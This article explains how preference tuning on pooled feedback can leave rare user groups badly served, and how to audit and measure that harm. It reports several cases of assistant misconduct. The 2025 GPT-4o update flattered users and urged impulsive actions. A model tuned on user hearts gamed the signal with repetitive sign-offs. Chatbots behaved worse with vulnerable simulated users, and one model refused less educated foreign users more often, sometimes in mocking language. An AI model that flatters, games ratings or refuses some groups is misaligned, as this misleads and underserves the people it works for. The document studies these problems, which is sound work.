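# Harm to rare user groups when AI assistants are tuned on average preferences

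## Preference tuning and what counts as harm to a group

Preference tuning is a stage in training AI assistants such as ChatGPT. After a language model has learned from a large body of text, its developers collect people's judgements of its answers and adjust the model to produce more of what people favour. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers usually pool the judgements by fitting one scoring rule to everybody's feedback, then train the assistant to score well under that rule. But people want different things from an assistant, and some give far more feedback than others. A group that is small, gives little feedback or has unusual preferences may get worse answers than other users, or even worse answers than the model would have given it without tuning.

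### From a comparison to a tuned model

Before any preference tuning, developers train the model to imitate good example answers, which produces the reference model. Imitation is limited because qualities like tone or politeness rarely have one correct answer to copy. People also find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians.

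Developers show a person a prompt and two answers, and record which answer the person picks. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of feedback on many models. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking a recent source. The user preferred the longer answer, but nobody can tell from the choice alone whether that was for its correctness, its caution or its length.

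To turn choices into numbers, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each answer y to a prompt x has some utility u(x, y) for the person choosing, and the chance of preferring y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(β · [u(x, y₁) − u(x, y₂)]), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, and β sets how sharply choices follow utility. If utilities run from 0 to 1 and β is 5, people choose an answer that is better by 0.2 about 73% of the time, and one that is better by 0.6 about 95% of the time. Adding the same amount to every answer's utility doesn't change anyone's choices, because only the differences matter. Choices reveal the strength of a preference only because people sometimes pick the answer they like less. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) point out in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that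 as β grows, people come closer to always picking the answer they like better, and a mild preference becomes indistinguishable from a strong one.

A reward model is the fitted version of this. Developers typically take a language model, replace its output layer with one that yields a single number r(x, y), and adjust it until the chosen answers tend to outscore the rejected ones. Formally, they minimise the average of

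−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where y_w is the winner of a comparison and y_l the loser. (β has dropped out because the fitted reward absorbs it.) If everyone's comparisons go into the same average, with no record of who made them, the result is a pooled reward. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe it as the utility of a "mythical user", an imaginary single person whose tastes would best explain choices that in fact came from many people.

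Next comes the policy, the rule π that gives each possible answer a probability. Developers want a policy with high reward, but the reward model is only reliable on answers that resemble its training data, and a policy with complete freedom tends to drift towards odd answers that happen to score well. They therefore charge for straying from the reference model:

maximise the average of r(x, y), minus λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

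The KL term (for Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average, over the answers the policy gives, of log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]. It is zero when the policy matches the reference model and grows as the two part ways. The number λ is the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective has an exact form:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) just makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, tuning reweights what the reference model would have done anyway. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal chances and one of them scores 0.5 higher. With λ at 1, the better-scoring answer gets a probability of about 62%. With λ at 0.1 it gets more than 99%. A weak penalty turns a small lead in reward into near certainty, which matters a good deal if the lead reflects a modest majority of raters. The formula has another consequence for unusual users: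 an answer that the reference model almost never gives needs a very large reward before the tuned model will give it often.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, noticed that one can run this formula backwards. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = λ log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + λ log Z(x). Both answers in a comparison share the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, and what remains involves only the policy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) minimises the average of

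−log σ(λ log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − λ log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)]).

This trains the assistant on the comparisons directly, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that it matched or beat the older procedure at summarising and at answering single questions. (They write β for the penalty strength, which invites confusion with the β of the Bradley–Terry model.)

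DPO still pools preferences by fitting one set to everybody, which is why Gölz and colleagues treat it as equivalent to RLHF in their analysis. Under less idealised conditions, the two can differ. Liu and colleagues judge that an explicit reward model can be the better choice when data are limited or the assumptions about preferences are wrong, and both conditions seem to fit a rare group.

### Who supplies the judgements

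Much of the feedback comes from paid annotators chosen by developers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) recounts that for InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI screened applicants partly by how often they agreed with its own researchers, with 75% agreement as a soft cut-off. A screen like that removes some dissent before the feedback is pooled. The market for this data is also opaque. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a course lecture, Lambert describes a typical contract with a data vendor as costing around $500,000, with much of the early work thrown away and the labelling instructions normally kept inside the lab.

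Users are the other source of preference data. Some products show two answers side by side and ask which is better, but a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one answer is easier to collect. Developers can tune directly on these single ratings with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, a method related to DPO, or train a classifier to predict the rating and use its output as a reward.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a classifier on a million examples to serve as a reward model, predicting when a user of its chatbot would leave a heart on a message. Users did so on about 0.1% of messages. The hearts clustered in conversations about companionship with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and users often left them to say goodbye. Someone who uses the assistant for tax questions, or who never reacts to anything, has almost no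 influence on a signal like this, however many such people there are.

Little public information is available about the preference data used to tune current models. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists interactions from people who use ChatGPT and Codex, subject to their settings and opt-outs, along with data from vendors and experienced professionals. It does not specifically mention preference ratings. Developers also use other AI models as judges. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that AI feedback is easy to scale but may carry over the judge's biases. When a model does the judging, a rare group's preferences affect tuning only through what that model has learned about people like them.

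### How a rare group loses

A group can do badly out of this process by quite different routes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

The simplest harm to a group is being outvoted. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, imagines annotators of whom 60% like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats. A model trained on the pooled feedback becomes direct, which does not suit the 40%. Someone in the minority on formality, level of detail and style gets an assistant that mismatches their preferences on all three. Collecting more feedback from the same population does not help, since it only measures the 60/40 split more precisely. Developers would have to change the training objective or give different people different answers.

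If each group has its own reward model, a small group has little data to train it on. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) uses an error bound for such a model that shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons the group has supplied, so a group with a hundredth of the data has a bound about ten times as wide. The paper also reports a simulation on film reviews with two constructed groups, a majority that liked positive reviews and a minority that liked concise ones. The minority's results deteriorated as its share fell, even though training explicitly aimed to help whichever group was doing worse. The minority needed a share of around 20% to come near parity with the majority, and most groups that anyone would call rare are far smaller than that. With separate reward models, more data does help, and so does using what the groups have in common.

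Exploitation differs from the other harms because a model can cause it by satisfying the ratings perfectly. Ratings are gameable when a model can raise them in ways that hurt the person giving them. Meta's experiment produced a mild case of a model optimizing for user feedback. In a live test, the version with the heaviest weight on hearts received 28% more of them, but its helpfulness and safety scores fell. Pushing the training too far led to repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

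A more serious case came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal for the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment that this signal, combined with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users who tried the update before launch had seemed to like it. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after launch.

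That account concerns users in general and contains no evidence that the model treated a vulnerable group differently from anyone else. The particular worry about rare groups is that a model might learn to behave badly only with people who reward it for doing so. The averages would then look fine, and more ratings of the same kind would make the problem worse.

### Ratings, preferences and welfare

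The GPT-4o episode showed that what people choose can differ from what is good for them, a distinction missing from the formulas. Choices also don't simply reveal preferences, as the economist Amartya Sen argued in 1973 (cited by Lambert). Annotators may even have no settled view and make one up on the spot. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing annotators who answered inconsistently from two feedback datasets flipped the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Some apparent disagreement is noise, but a developer who filters out "noisy" annotators can easily filter out a rare group along with them.

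In the Bradley–Terry model, utility is whatever drives a person's choices. Gölz and colleagues and Brodkey and colleagues both call average utility "social welfare", as economists do, but a theorem about that average applies to people's actual good only to the extent that they choose what is good for them. This assumption seems tolerable for outvoting and thin data, because someone who wants caveats and doesn't get them is worse served in the ordinary sense. For exploitation, the assumption fails by definition, so a developer has to look for the harm in something other than the ratings. However, a developer who overrides a rare group's stated wishes for its own good may be wrong about what that good is.

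### Harm compared with what

Judging whether tuning harmed a group requires a baseline to compare the outcome with. Anyone training or judging an assistant has to choose this baseline first, and the choice can reverse the conclusion about whether the group was harmed.

One candidate is the best the group could have had. Write U_k(π) for the average utility that group k gets from policy π. Group regret is then

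R_k(π) = (the highest U_k that any policy achieves) − U_k(π).

Mukherjee and colleagues measure it this way, leaving the KL penalty out of the comparison. Distortion expresses the same comparison as a ratio. It is the group's best achievable utility divided by the utility it gets, so 1 means no loss. Gölz and colleagues introduced distortion for alignment methods as a measure for the whole population, and Brodkey and colleagues apply it to each group separately.

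The ratio has two weaknesses. First, it depends on where utility has its zero. If a group could have had 0.9 and gets 0.8, its distortion is 1.125. Subtracting 0.7 from both figures raises the distortion to 2, though nobody's choices between answers would change and regret is still 0.1. Second, it depends on which policies can count as "best". Both papers on distortion allow only policies within a fixed KL distance of the reference model. If the reference model is poor for some group, every policy near it may be poor too, and the group's distortion could still be close to 1. If the permitted distance were zero, the reference model would be the only policy allowed, and every group's distortion would be exactly 1.

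Measuring a group's outcome against the best result it could get is also a demanding standard. Brodkey and colleagues describe two equally common types of user who want opposite answers. Any fixed policy yields an average utility of one half, while a policy that adapts to who is asking can give everyone a utility of 1. An assistant that treats all users alike will therefore always have some regret for at least one group. Regret measures what a group is missing, but it doesn't establish whether the group was owed it.

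A second candidate baseline is the assistant before tuning, so that a group is harmed if tuning lowered its utility. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Applied to groups, this means that no group's average falls and at least one rises, though individual members may still lose. Anyone making such a claim needs to state the starting point. When Gârbacea calls personalisation a "genuine Pareto improvement", the comparison is with an assistant already tuned on pooled preferences, and an assistant could pass that test while remaining worse for some group than the untuned model. For an update to a live product, the natural baseline is the previous release, which is what OpenAI went back to.

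Finally, one can compare a group with other groups. The film-review simulation's 20% figure, which is how large the minority must be to do about as well as the majority, is based on this comparison. Comparing utility across people is hard, because choices between answers show only how each person's own utility differs between those answers. The comparison can also mislead, because a developer can close the gap between groups by serving everyone badly.

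An invented example shows how far these standards can diverge. The reference model gives a majority a utility of 0.60 and a rare group 0.45. The best any policy could do is 0.90 for the majority and 0.80 for the rare group. Any fall below the reference model counts as harm, as does regret above 0.10 or a gap between the groups above 0.10.

| Policy | Majority's utility | Rare group's utility | Rare group's regret | Change from reference model | Gap to majority |
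|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 (harm) | +0.05 | 0.40 (harm) |
| Equalised | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 (harm) | −0.05 (harm) | 0 |
| Personalised | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.05 | +0.30 | 0.15 (harm) |

The pooled policy is a Pareto improvement on the reference model, meaning that tuning left nobody worse off, but the rare group gets well under two-thirds of what it could have had. The equalised policy passes a check for gaps between groups, but it leaves both groups worse off than before tuning. The personalised policy fails only on the gap, most of which would remain even if each group had its own best policy. Population averages are a poor guide here. If the rare group makes up 10% of users, moving from the pooled policy to the personalised one raises that group's utility by half but raises average utility only from 0.86 to 0.885, a difference that is easy to overlook.

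I would not treat any of these measures as decisive, but I would not weigh them equally either. Leaving a group worse off than it was with the earlier assistant is the hardest outcome to excuse, and checking for it does not require comparing utility between people. Regret measures how much room for improvement is left. A gap is mainly a reason to look for its cause.

### Which groups

All of this requires a list of groups, and the harms that can be detected depend on which groups are listed. Researchers most often start from demographic traits. Mukherjee and colleagues cite work that compared language models' opinions with those of 60 demographic groups in the United States and found marked misalignment with some of them. Such traits are easier to use in a survey, where people state their age or religion, than in a running product, where most users never do. Language is easier to identify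 because it is usually clear from the prompt. Comparing users by language is also likely to uncover harm because, as Gârbacea notes, preference datasets come mostly from English-speaking, Western and educated people.

Vulnerability is harder to identify. It may last only a week, and the person may not mention it or know about it. A developer who wants to protect people in a mental health crisis has to either infer who they are from what they write, which will miss some and wrongly flag others, or apply the same protections to every user.

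One can also define a group by its members' rare preferences. This definition matches the outvoting problem exactly, but membership then changes with the question. Someone with common tastes in recipes may have rare ones in medical advice. When group membership is unknown, an algorithm can look for clusters of annotators who make similar choices, a fallback that Mukherjee and colleagues mention. Clustering needs no personal data, but a small cluster may not stand out from the noise, so the method is weakest for rare groups.

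Under each definition, the group share p_k is the fraction of users who belong to group k. It can differ from the group's share of the feedback, as the Meta hearts example shows. Groups also overlap. An elderly, recently bereaved Welsh speaker belongs to at least three groups but gets one answer to each question. Treating every combination of traits as its own group avoids conflicts between groups, but ten yes-or-no traits make 1,024 combinations, most with hardly any data. Brodkey and colleagues handle overlapping groups without splitting them this way, provided that developers name the groups in advance and the system can identify their members in both training and use. Account settings, custom instructions and saved memory reveal some memberships. When they don't reveal who belongs to a group, a developer can still estimate the harm to that group from a survey, but cannot give its members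 a separate policy.

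## Measuring how well an assistant serves each group

The simplest way to audit an assistant by group is to hold the question fixed and change who is asking. The auditor scores the answers each group gets and compares them with a baseline, such as another group's answers or those of an earlier version of the model. Finding a difference is easier than finding its cause. The difference may come from preference tuning, the pretraining text, the example answers the model learned to imitate, or the system prompt, which is the standing instructions a product adds to every conversation. When a second model plays the user, the difference may also come from how that model plays the role.

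### The same question from different users

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3-8B on multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a short biography of the supposed user. The biographies varied in education, command of English and country of origin, and the control had no biography. On the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than in the control. On 1,000 science exam questions the differences were smaller, and GPT-4's could have been due to chance. Users who were both less educated and non-native speakers fared worst. Among highly educated users, country of origin made almost no difference for GPT-4 and Llama, but Claude did worse for Iranians.

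A count of wrong answers would have missed that Claude's refusal rate also varied with the user's biography. Claude refused to answer almost 11% of the time for less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when it was given no biography. The researchers read the refusals and found patronising or mocking language in 44% of those addressed to less educated users.

These models date from 2023 and 2024. People rarely open a chat with a biography, although an assistant with memory can carry the same facts into every chat. Language models wrote many of the biographies, which Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge may be caricatures. They suggest RLHF as a cause, because raters who know little about a subject may reward answers that confirm what they already believe. They tested only finished models, so this explanation remains a guess.

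A one-line biography poorly represents someone in a mental health crisis, and harm to them may build up over a conversation. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had a language model play the user for up to ten turns with nine chatbots, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Three psychiatrists wrote 30 user profiles, each pairing one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with one of six aims, such as winning approval for a risky plan. Running each profile three times with each chatbot produced 810 conversations, and another model scored the chatbot's behaviour from 1 (nothing concerning) to 10 (clearly harmful).

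Scores were highest for psychosis and mania and lowest for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Simulated users with the same aims but no vulnerability drew significantly lower scores, so the chatbots behaved worse with vulnerable users. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with an average of 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02, and Grok 4 did worst. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except at xAI, the maker of Grok. Because Claude models had played both the user and the judge, the team retested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles, and Claude's score rose to 1.9.

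Twenty-seven clinicians also rated a sample of the exchanges. Their ratings correlated at 0.49 with the automated judge's and at only 0.41 with each other's. The judge was about as dependable as a second clinician, but the clinicians disagreed considerably among themselves.

The simulated users were instructed to steer the chatbot towards a safety failure, so the scores show how badly a chatbot can behave under pressure but are weak evidence of how often real patients meet such behaviour. When Weilnhammer and colleagues rewrote the user message just before a chatbot's first seriously concerning reply in a calmer tone, the new reply scored much lower. They accessed the models through developer interfaces, without the system prompts, filters and memory of the consumer products. The products' own instructions therefore can't explain the results, but the experiment can't separate the effects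 of pretraining from those of later training. The researchers suggest that tuning rewards supportive habits such as validation, which then feed the delusions of someone with psychosis. This is plausible, but the experiment included no untuned model for comparison.

### Before and after tuning

To measure the effect of tuning, an auditor needs copies of the model from before and after it. The prompt format can also affect the results, because a pretrained model continues a text while an assistant is tuned to use a chat format. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) therefore ran Llama 3.1 8B in three conditions: the pretrained model with a plain prompt, the tuned model with the same plain prompt, and the tuned model with its chat format. Any difference between the first two comes from the training, and any difference between the last two comes from the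 format. But the publicly released tuned model was trained both to imitate example answers (the supervised stage) and on preferences, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these two stages.

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, got further by choosing open models whose developers had mostly also released the intermediate version. They compared nine versions of models built on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. To test dialects, they used transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints and the other guesses a secret word. The model read the conversation up to the correct guess and had to supply the word. Before tuning, the models got only about 5% to 8% right and did equally badly with American, Indian and Nigerian speakers. After tuning, the gap between dialects was as large as 17.1 percentage points.

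Most of that gap came from the supervised stage. In one Mistral model, learning to imitate example answers raised accuracy by 29.3 points for American speakers, 20.3 for Nigerian speakers and 15.2 for Indian speakers. Preference tuning had a much smaller effect, though in one model it gave American English a further significant gain. Someone who compared only the first and last versions would have wrongly attributed most of the gap to preference tuning. Accuracy for Indian and Nigerian speakers also rose relative to the pretrained model, but by less.

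On a test of finding answers in a passage, every tuned assistant did worse in Bengali than the pretrained model it was built from, by between 0.8% and 12.7%. Two of the four assistants improved in most other languages, even though the developers had meant to train in English. Ryan and colleagues traced the improvement in one of them, Tülu, to its supervised training data, 13% of which was in other languages. Only 71 of the roughly 1.3 million examples in that data were in Bengali, and another assistant's supervised data contained no Bengali.

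To measure opinions, they compared the models' answers to 245 survey questions with those of people in seven countries. Llama 2's answers were 2.5 points closer to Nigerian opinion than to American opinion before tuning, and 3.5 points closer to American opinion afterward. Agreement with Jordan and China also fell relative to agreement with the United States, while agreement with Germany and Australia did not.

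This study isolates the effect of preference tuning only in the three assistants that learned from GPT-4's preferences, which limits its use as evidence about human feedback. The fourth, Llama 2 Chat, learned from people's preferences, but Meta never released its supervised version, so outside researchers cannot separate the effect of preference tuning from that of supervised training.

Tuning can also reduce a harm. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) compared OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models before and after reinforcement learning, with the user's name stored in the assistant's memory or custom instructions. Another model rated the answers for harmful gender stereotypes, which fell significantly in every task selected. The comparison isolates the last stage of training, though that stage may include rewards other than human preferences.

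*Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) used DPO to train models to give the answers typical of a named group. Even with this direct targeting, gains were larger for Democrats than Republicans, and for women than men, on all four base models, with no clear gap by education or income. Gains are measured against the same untuned model, so the differences come from the tuning and its data, not from where each group started.

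### Inside the reward model

An auditor can also test the reward model instead of the assistant. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) took 1,843 items from a standard test in which a reward model should score the better of two answers higher, and used software to rewrite the prompts and answers with features of African American Language, a variety of English that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak. All 17 reward models were less accurate on the rewritten items, by 4 points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. When a prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in mainstream wording, one reward model scored a refusal higher than an answer that gave out a PIN, but the order reversed when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

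The reward models also gave higher scores to replies in mainstream English when the prompt was in African American Language, so training on those scores would push an assistant to switch dialect. It is less clear that users would mind, since Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used it as less desirable than one that used standard English. The loss of accuracy is therefore better evidence of poor service than the switch in dialect.

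However, it depends on machine rewriting and on the assumption that the better answer stays better after the rewrite. On 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written or translated, the results were mixed, and slightly more reward models favoured African American Language than disfavoured it. Those texts came largely from social media and had no prompts, so they are a poor match for what reward models normally score.

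A biased reward model doesn't always produce a biased assistant. Ryan and colleagues asked one reward model to score 181 countries as answers to 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag. Its ranking closely followed American opinion in a 2017 Gallup poll (a correlation of 0.93 across the countries polled). The reward model's developers had used it to tune an assistant, but that assistant didn't share the ranking and stayed close to other models with the same pretraining, probably because such questions rarely came up during tuning. Evaluators who find a problem in a reward model therefore still need to test the assistant itself.

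### Asking the groups themselves

Tone, caution and values have no right answer as accuracy does, so auditing them requires judgements from members of each group. A language model can stand in for missing raters at low cost, but it is least reliable for the rare groups that the audit most needs to hear from. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) tested pretrained and tuned versions of 11 models by asking them to rate texts for qualities such as offensiveness and politeness. Telling a pretrained model to answer as a member of a group moved its ratings towards that group's, whichever group it was. In the tuned versions, the same instruction still worked for majority groups, but for minorities it moved ratings away from the group's, mainly on offensiveness.

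*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), the source of the South African example in the first section, collected ratings from 1,500 real people born in 75 countries. They held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and rated the answers from 1 to 100. The models' ranking depended on who rated them. One model rose seven places among participants in Africa, and another fell seven places among those in Asia. The sample includes only English speakers and still leans white, Western and educated.

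Kirk and colleagues then used the ratings to show how a better average can hide worse results for some groups. They repeatedly drew 100 people from the American sample, chose the model those people rated highest on average, and measured how well it suited everyone else. Drawing only white raters seemed to give better results for the population as a whole than drawing a representative 100, but non-white participants were worse off. The study compared finished models and did not tune any, but a developer who picks a release by its average rating makes the same choice. The most popular model was people's favourite only 45% of the time when they saw it beside up to three others.

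Users are similarly divided over more recent models. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, collected conversations with 28 models from 23,404 people in the United States and Britain, covering 22 demographic groups. Preferences differed more by age than by any other trait, and a model's rank could shift substantially from one age group to another. Neither dataset isolates the effect of preference tuning, since both compare finished models that differ in other ways too.

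All these people could choose only among the answers they were shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model produces four secular replies, a religious user will pick one of them and will appear satisfied in the data.

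Researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, offering each a choice of answers that expressed different values. Preferences varied widely within every country, but the English answers of 21 models clustered around values that matched the preferences of only 41% of people. When a model generated four answers in the usual way, the set included one with traditional values just 15% of the time. Asking it for four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%.

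Models tuned on ordinary sets of candidate answers expressed a target value hardly better than before, while those tuned on the more varied sets beat the original model 70% to 90% of the time. The prompts and training methods were the same, so the difference came from the candidate answers. But GPT-4o stood in for the annotators, choosing the preferred answers, and also judged the results, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from the data, not what real people would have taught it.

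Zhang and colleagues used the varied sets to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, compared with 1% in PRISM. PRISM has only one person per prompt, but Community Alignment has 2,582 prompts that at least ten people each judged, so an auditor can see how a population splits over the same answers.

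Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested how the choice of raters affects a model in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (AAAI 2026). They collected 27,375 ratings of answers to gender-related prompts from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. They then tuned seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters with DPO, changing only which group's ratings they used and keeping the number of ratings equal. Models tuned on women's ratings were less toxic than those tuned on men's, by about 3.5 points. Models tuned on liberals' ratings showed about 5 points more "emotional awareness" than those tuned on conservatives' ratings, and models tuned on white participants' ratings showed about 5 points more than those tuned on Black participants' ratings.

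These effects are smaller than those of some technical choices. Keeping every rating cut toxicity by 0.242 on the study's scale, while taking the majority vote on each answer cut it by 0.158. Using only answers on which all raters agreed cut it by 0.039, but people disagreed about 85% of the answers, so there was presumably little data left to train on. The amount of data can't explain all of these differences, because averaging the ratings and picking one at random both leave a single rating per answer, yet averaging cut toxicity by 0.229 and random choice by 0.146. Ratings on a five-point scale cut toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.198 for yes-or-no ratings. When the team trained for low toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO cut toxicity by 0.159 and a reinforcement learning method called GRPO cut it by only 0.020.

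This design isolates the effect of the preference data from the effects of pretraining and system prompts. But GPT-4o-mini scored the tuned models, and the study didn't ask Black participants whether they preferred the model tuned on Black participants' feedback. Ali and colleagues show that annotators' identity affects the result, but not that each group is better served by its own feedback.

### How many conversations a rare group needs

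Some harms are too rare to show up in a few hundred ratings, and a developer will look for them in ordinary traffic. Suppose the true rate of harmful answers is h. The chance of seeing none in n independent conversations is (1 − h)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − h)ⁿ = 0.05, so h = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. With 100,000 clean conversations, a developer can rule out an overall rate above 0.003%.

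The same audit is far weaker for a group that makes up 0.1% of traffic. Only about 100 of the conversations come from its members, so the limit on their rate of harm is about 3%, a thousand times higher than the overall limit. If one in forty of the group's conversations were harmful, the audit would still have about an 8% chance of finding no harm.

| Group's share of traffic | Its conversations in a random 100,000 | Upper limit if all are clean | Random conversations needed for a limit of 0.1% |
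|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 3% | 3 million |
| 0.01% | 10 | 26% | 30 million |

Even these limits are too low. If the judge catches only half of all harmful answers, the limit of 3% becomes 6%. If the 100 conversations come from ten people, and each person's conversations all have the same outcome, the effective sample size is ten and the limit is 26%. A developer who checks 50 groups and wants all 50 limits to hold at once with 95% confidence has to replace the 3 in 3/n with about 7.

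The clinical audit is small by this standard. Each chatbot met each vulnerability in 18 conversations, so even a chatbot that never failed could have a true failure rate as high as about 15% with the same simulated users. Comparisons of quality also have little data for some groups. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reports vote counts for 15 models in the dataset that Petrova and colleagues collected. One ethnic group supplied 14,266 votes and another 1,392. The 15 models form 105 pairs, so the smaller group averaged about 13 votes per pair, which gives a margin of error of roughly 27 percentage points either way.

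The usual remedy is oversampling, which means collecting more conversations from a rare group than its share would provide. Three thousand clean conversations with its members give a limit of 0.1% without anyone reading 3 million others. The group's own rate needs no correction, but to get an overall rate, the auditor has to multiply each group's rate by its share p_k and add the results. Kirk and colleagues did something like this for PRISM. The pool of online workers leaned heavily towards Europe and North America, so they ran 33 separate country studies with quotas to even out the regions. Recruits may still differ from the group's actual users, both in who they are and in what they ask.

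Oversampling a group requires knowing who belongs to it. Where nobody has recorded membership, a developer can train a classifier to guess it from what people write, but if the group is rare, most of the conversations it flags may come from other people. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations come from the group, and the classifier recognises 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 90 conversations from the group and 999 from other people. If the assistant causes harm in a tenth of the group's conversations and in no others, the harm rate among flagged conversations is under 1%, which understates the group's rate of 10%. If no harm is found in any of the 1,089 flagged conversations, the upper limit on the harm rate seems to be 0.28%, but only 90 of them come from the group, so the limit for the group is still over 3%. The classifier does make human review less work, since the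 group's share rises from 0.1% of all conversations to 8% of those flagged, although the ten it missed may come from members who write least like the rest of the group.

When group membership is private, people asked about it may refuse to answer or lie. Survey researchers sometimes protect people by having each person flip a coin, answer truthfully on heads, and give a random yes or no on tails. A "yes" then doesn't prove that someone is a member. In the same 100,000 conversations, though, about 75 members would say yes along with nearly 25,000 other people, so this method makes a rare group hard to detect.

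Volunteers who disclose their group membership to an independent researcher are a better source, if they exist. Few people will volunteer during a psychotic episode, and recruiting them for a test that might harm them would be hard to justify. Simulation avoids both problems, and an auditor can run as many simulated conversations as the budget allows. But the 3/n limit then applies to the simulated users, and running more conversations doesn't make those users more like real ones.

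## Finding out whether pooled feedback is the cause

When an audit shows that preference tuning left a rare group badly served, the pooled reward is an obvious possible cause, but the reward model may also have had too few comparisons from that group to learn from. To tell these causes apart, a developer needs to know what a pooled reward learns when people disagree.

### A worked case

Take one prompt with two answers, A and B. Nine in ten users mildly prefer A and choose it 60% of the time. The other tenth strongly prefer B and choose it 99% of the time. If every user is equally likely to supply a comparison, A wins this share of them:

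0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.541.

With two answers, only the gap between their scores affects the pooled reward's fit. The loss is smallest when σ(r_A − r_B) equals the observed share preferring A, 0.541, so r_A − r_B = log(0.541 / 0.459) ≈ 0.164.

Average utility requires a different calculation, which starts with each group's own gap. Setting β to 1 puts utility in log-odds. The majority's gap is log(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.405 in favour of A, and the minority's is log(0.99 / 0.01) ≈ 4.595 in favour of B. The average is

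0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 4.595 ≈ −0.095,

so B is the better answer on average and the pooled reward has the order wrong. Tuning then magnifies the mistake. If the reference model gives the two answers equal chances and λ is 0.1, the tuned model gives A about 84% of the time. Had the developer tuned on the true average, it would give A about 28% of the time.

The mistake comes from averaging people's probabilities of choosing A instead of averaging their utilities. The logistic curve is nearly flat at its ends, so a very strong preference shifts the probability of a choice barely more than a strong one does. In the table, only the minority's probability of choosing B changes.

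| Minority's chance of choosing B | A's lead in the pooled reward | A's lead in average utility | Model tuned on pooled reward gives A | Model tuned on average utility gives A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.201 | 0.145 | 88% | 81% |
| 99% | 0.164 | −0.095 | 84% | 28% |
| 99.9% | 0.161 | −0.326 | 83% | 4% |

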